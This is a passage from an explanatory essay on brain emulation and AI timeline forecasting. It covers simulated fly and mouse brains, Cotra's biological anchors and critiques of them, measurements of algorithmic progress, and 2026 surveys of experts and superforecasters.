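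Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, using criteria they had written down in advance, and seven passed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 per cent of their target's synapses. Several others failed because of something the map does not record. One neuron triggers a fly's escape jump partly through unmapped electrical junctions, and its pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity on one side of the body, so they turned the fly the wrong way when the model had no background activity to reduce.

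The model's sense of smell differed most from the real animal's. Every odour activated 68 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a live fly, because a loop of neurons kept exciting itself once it had started. The researchers had to reduce one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its assumed strength to bring the figure into the fly's range.

This error also spoiled learning. The researchers added a rule that weakens certain synapses when the fly receives a punishment signal. All 20 flies approached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But the flies also learned to avoid the odour when they were punished without it, because the cells that should have signalled the odour were always active. When the researchers reduced the strength of that one class of synapse, the flies learned only if the odour and the punishment came together.

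### Mice, rats and people

The most ambitious attempts to simulate a mammal's brain began long before anybody had the data they needed. In 2009 Henry Markram, the founder of Blue Brain, told a TED audience that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. Switzerland gave the project roughly 20 million francs a year for much of its life, which ended in 2024. Its main result, in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Nobody had mapped that piece of tissue, so the team inferred the wiring from the shapes of about a thousand neurons and from rules about where their branches would meet. The model reproduced several findings about cortical activity that the team had not built in.

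Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 for funding of up to a billion euros over ten years, and he had promised to simulate the human brain within that time. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that the project was too narrow and badly run. After a review, the project changed its leadership and gave up simulation as its central aim. It ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It did not produce an emulation of a human brain, but it left other useful results: a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing services, chips that imitate neurons, and personalised brain models that surgeons were testing as a guide to epilepsy operations.

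The projects' failure to meet these promises is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because they tried to simulate brains whose wiring nobody had mapped. It is stronger evidence that more computing power does not make up for missing data.

The best mammalian data so far appeared in 2025. An American project called MICrONS recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and that this holds across layers and visual areas. The researchers could compare thousands of pairs of neurons because they had both kinds of data from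 one animal.

Computers can already run far larger models than such data can support. In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The model divides each neuron into many compartments, but it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex, because much of its wiring follows statistical rules and it leaves out learning and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated a network of 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The network did not think like a person, and the group had estimated its connections from brain scans that cannot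 show individual neurons.

### Whether copying needs no theory

The fly models partly support Bostrom's claim that people can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, because Shiu's group did not have to explain feeding before their program could predict which neurons cause it. But a copy of a human brain would need three kinds of information that a wiring map does not contain, and supplying each takes some theory.

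Synapse strength is the most obvious of these. Modellers usually count the synapses between two neurons and assume that all are equally strong. They also use a neuron's predicted transmitter to infer whether it excites or inhibits others, and one wrong prediction can matter. In Minnick's simulated fly, a pair of large cells that should inhibit the mushroom body excites it instead. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, calls a model of this kind "a twin of the wiring" rather than a twin of the living brain.

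Neuromodulators are harder still, because they can make the same wiring behave differently when an animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of these chemicals. Zanichelli and colleagues found that most brain models leave neuromodulators out, although the worm experiments suggest that some act almost as fast as synapses.

The last gap is plasticity, the ways experience changes synapses. A copy without it would stay as it was at the moment of the scan. It might recognise an old friend, but it could not learn a new job or perhaps even follow a long argument, so it would not have human-level intelligence. To make it learn, programmers would have to supply the brain's learning rules, which Bostrom's bottom-up route also requires. Copying a brain therefore avoids the need to educate a toddler machine, but researchers would still have to find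 out how brains learn.

Advocates of emulation accept these gaps and regard them as problems of measurement. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to start with worms, fly brains and zebrafish larvae, where researchers can measure wiring, molecules and activity in the same animal. They would learn which details a faithful copy needs and how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. They could then apply the same method to mammals, whose neurons nobody can record in full. A newer kind of microscopy helps by swelling the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it can label particular proteins at the same time. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed a similar programme for the worm, in which laboratories would activate every neuron and measure the effect on the others. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work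 directly on emulation, so slow progress may partly reflect a lack of effort.

Some errors may also be harmless, because solving the software problem does not require copying a particular person. Worms with substantially different synapses all behave like worms, and Minnick's fly still found most of its odours after losing a random 20 per cent of its neurons. A human emulation with many small, random errors might also think well.

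Systematic errors are more dangerous. When Minnick and colleagues removed the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses, the fly stopped finding anything, and misjudging one class of synapse made every odour seem nearly the same to it. A rule for inferring a synapse's strength from its structure could lead to such an error throughout a human brain. A rule learned from small animals might also not carry over. Mineault notes that a fly's wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

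If the first human emulation produced only noise or seizures, its builders would have to work out which missing detail or details caused the failure. Researchers could compare the fly model's mushroom body with thousands of experiments on live flies and see that far too many of the model's cells were active. For most of the human brain, the builders would have no such recordings, so they would need some idea of what the circuits should do.

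## Forecasts of when the software would be ready

By 2026 neither brain-like learning nor copying a brain had produced a human-level program. Bostrom had said only that the time needed was hard to analyse rigorously. Researchers after him collected old predictions, built detailed models and measured how fast AI software improves, but their forecasts still differ by decades.

### Bostrom's own dates

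In 1998 Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles to imitate them by 2012. He called this "a wild guess" and based it mainly on progress since 1982, when computational neuroscience hardly existed. But past progress does not show how much remains to be learned, and in 2026 neuroscientists still lacked a full set of the brain's learning rules. His hardware forecasts, which extended a measured trend, were much more accurate.

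In the 2003 article Bostrom gave no date for the software. He argued that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. He asked people to take the possibility of such AI within fifty years seriously, which is easier to defend than the guess about 2012 because it is reasonable whether the chance is 20 per cent or 80 per cent.

The 1998 paper had set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. In a note added in March 2008, he wrote that one could also make a case against this, and he put the chance at less than 50 per cent. His estimate was for superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, not for human-level AI.

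### Ninety-five earlier predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Experts made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

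Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about such predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. In the 55 cases where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the predictions better. Of the 62 experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

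Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Research on expertise would suggest this, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had received such feedback on this question.

The comparison with failed predictions is weak because there were only fifteen, and a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date was fairly close. People who publish a date may also be unusual. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* cites Donald Michie's early survey of 63 researchers, who were less optimistic than the six people in the database who had made public statements in that period. The disagreement among experts is harder to dismiss, because their dates often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong whenever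 AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished problems that need "grind" from problems that need "insight". Managers can predict fairly well when a team will finish a video game, because they know what work remains. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. AI could be even harder to predict, because nobody knows which insights it needs, or whether it needs any. Forecasters who expect AI to arrive when computers reach a certain speed assume that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often did not argue for this assumption.

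Their example, the Riemann hypothesis, later became a small test of such forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, with a computer-checked proof. That does not make the forecast wrong, but a proof in 2039 would have fitted it equally well.

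### Cotra's calculation from biology

Ajeya Cotra tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. She worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. She assumed the builders would use the methods of 2020 on a much larger scale.

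Her main estimate of the computation needed multiplies three numbers:

1. The operations the model performs in the time it takes to process what a person processes in a second. She used about 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for less sophisticated designs.
2. The horizon length, which is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
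3. The number of such stretches of experience that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters. She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for years. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. If the horizon is a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times the computation.

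She also considered three other comparisons, or "anchors". The table gives her medians and weights as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* reports them.

| What training would resemble | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
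| A brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low.

Cotra then estimated when a project could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that software would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on one training run could rise to 1 per cent of the largest national economy. She arrived at an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

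### Whether the brain's cost is relevant

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach. He said the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. The first follows a steady trend, the second is much harder to measure, and people know almost nothing about the third.

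Biology gives a figure for the operations a brain uses, but in Yudkowsky's words "the resource gets consumed differently" in a machine. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing operations was no better, and seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AIs use operations than about how they use energy.

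He was nevertheless confident that some program could match a person with fewer operations than a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must do a great deal in parallel, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A machine can do parallel work in sequence with little extra computation, but sequential work often cannot be done in parallel.

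Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued her method as a way to set limits on when AI would arrive. On this view, training a huge network with known methods is an expensive fallback, and a better idea would only bring AI sooner.

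That is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify 2050 as a central estimate. If people are likely to find a cheaper program first, the date when they can afford the expensive one is too late. The limit also holds only if the fallback works. Cotra could calculate the cost of training a network as large as a brain, but not whether that network would think as well as a brain.

### How Cotra's forecast changed

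Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the original error to software. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but Epoch AI's later figure was 200 per cent, a tripling. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 and the second by about 59,000.

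She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. She then lowered the rate further because a narrow, well-defined test is easier to improve on than general ability. She had also warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's acceleration of AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model, which gave 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches current opinion, but that agreement does not test the model. Nobody has yet observed how much computation the target takes, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get that number from biology.

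Yudkowsky thought researchers would probably find a new approach before Cotra's method succeeded, and that forecast has a mixed record too. Around 2024, models began to do long "thinking" before answering. Alexander considers this a real change but not a new paradigm, and he attributes most of the improvement since 2020 to more computing power.

### Measuring software progress

In 1998 there was no curve for software progress like the one for computer speed. Researchers have since built one by measuring how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same result. To separate the effects of software and hardware, one group ran 2019 programs for solving logic puzzles on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years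 of better hardware.

That account comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, training data, date and error in predicting text. They fitted a formula in which a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. Growth in computing power still contributed more to the total improvement than better software did.

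Later estimates measure different things:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests of ability and gets gains of about four to eight times a year in training. One of its intervals runs from no gain at all to tenfold.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on the price of running a finished model that reaches a fixed score on difficult science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the gain is 3.2 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.
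- *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for published estimates of the fall in training computation.

A sixtyfold gain and a threefold gain lead to very different forecasts. Some of the gap comes from statistical noise, and some from treating software progress as a single number.

### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assumed in their main model that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho's rate implied that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

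First they took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing older networks with transformers, gave a predicted gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9 times.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network for text, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extending the resulting curves to the large training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and from a better division of computing power between model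 size and training text.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest test network had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's curve would change the total considerably. But the basic finding makes it hard to give a single rate of progress, because correct measurements can differ depending on the design used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory invents nothing new and trains ever larger versions of one transformer variant. Its models seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs trained with the same compute, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison there is no progress.

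The comparison with hardware also depends on scale. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, while a decade of steadily improving chips would give a 32-fold improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development depend on how algorithms and computing power combine. Economists usually multiply the quality of the algorithms by the amount of computing power, so a thousandfold better algorithm is as good as a thousand times as many chips. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only up to the level that the available computing power can exploit, so a sudden leap in software would do little until people had built more computers.

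*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that growth in computing power explains most of the progress of the leading models, but it finds the largest software gains below the frontier, where the computation needed for modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because a "modest" recent language model is still far larger than their test networks, and the two groups measured different abilities. Given these differences, nobody can yet say in general how software gains vary with scale.

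### From a rate to a date

Forecasters often combine progress in software with two other trends. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by a factor of 2.5 and software efficiency by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of about 11 times, which the paper rounds down to 10. Only the factor of 3 is progress in software. If spending stopped growing, the combined factor would fall to 4.5.

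A forecaster gets a date by dividing the logarithm of the remaining gap by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The growth rate can be measured roughly, but the size of the gap depends on how much computation the unknown program needs. If that amount is uncertain by a factor of 10¹⁰, the earliest and latest dates are about 21 years apart when growth is threefold a year, because 3²¹ is about 10¹⁰, and 10 years apart when growth is tenfold. Measuring the growth rate perfectly would not remove this uncertainty.

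A leading training run in 2026 performs roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If software has become three times as efficient every year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations, already more than Cotra's figure for a human lifetime. If this 2020-equivalent total grows tenfold a year, training runs would reach her short-horizon figure in about three years, her long-horizon figure in eight and her evolution figure in twelve. If it grows threefold a year, they would take about six, sixteen and twenty-five years.

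Fast growth therefore makes the choice of anchor less important, but it may not last. If the cost of a run started at a billion dollars and grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach Cotra's limit of 1 per cent of the American economy, roughly $300 billion, in a little over six years. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. Bostrom's hardware forecast was easier because he could compare the speed of computers with an estimate for the brain. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what it takes to find a human-level program, except by assuming that the search will resemble something in biology.

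### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May of that year among AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI would exist by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

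Because of the condition, an expert who gave these typical answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent, half of 80. The question was also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be earlier or later than its actual arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of an earlier result after readers noticed that panellists had predicted one another's opinions, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

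The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the accuracy of such panels. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 people, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. But questions about the next three years with clear answers are a poor test of forecasts for 2050.

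Individual researchers mostly expect AI sooner than the panel does. Alexander puts the range of current opinion in 2026 at the late 2020s to the 2040s, apart from people who think today's methods will fail. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that nearly all the forecasters it follows who changed their dates in 2025 made them later, and all who changed them between January and April 2026 made them earlier. The evidence may have changed direction, but if the forecasters are all reacting to the latest few models, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

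Forecasters are not all predicting the same thing. FutureSearch (2026), which also tracks these forecasts, defines AGI as the ability to automate most purely cognitive work with better quality, speed and cost than people, and admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the researchers included. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI could still be worse than people at many other jobs.

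The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how much a definition can affect a forecast. The institute also asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, about twenty years before their dates for AGI.

The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Solving the software problem requires only a program that performs intellectual tasks about as well as people do. A program that matched an average worker at all of these tasks but cost a hundred times as much would solve the problem, but it would not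 count as AGI under the survey's definition.
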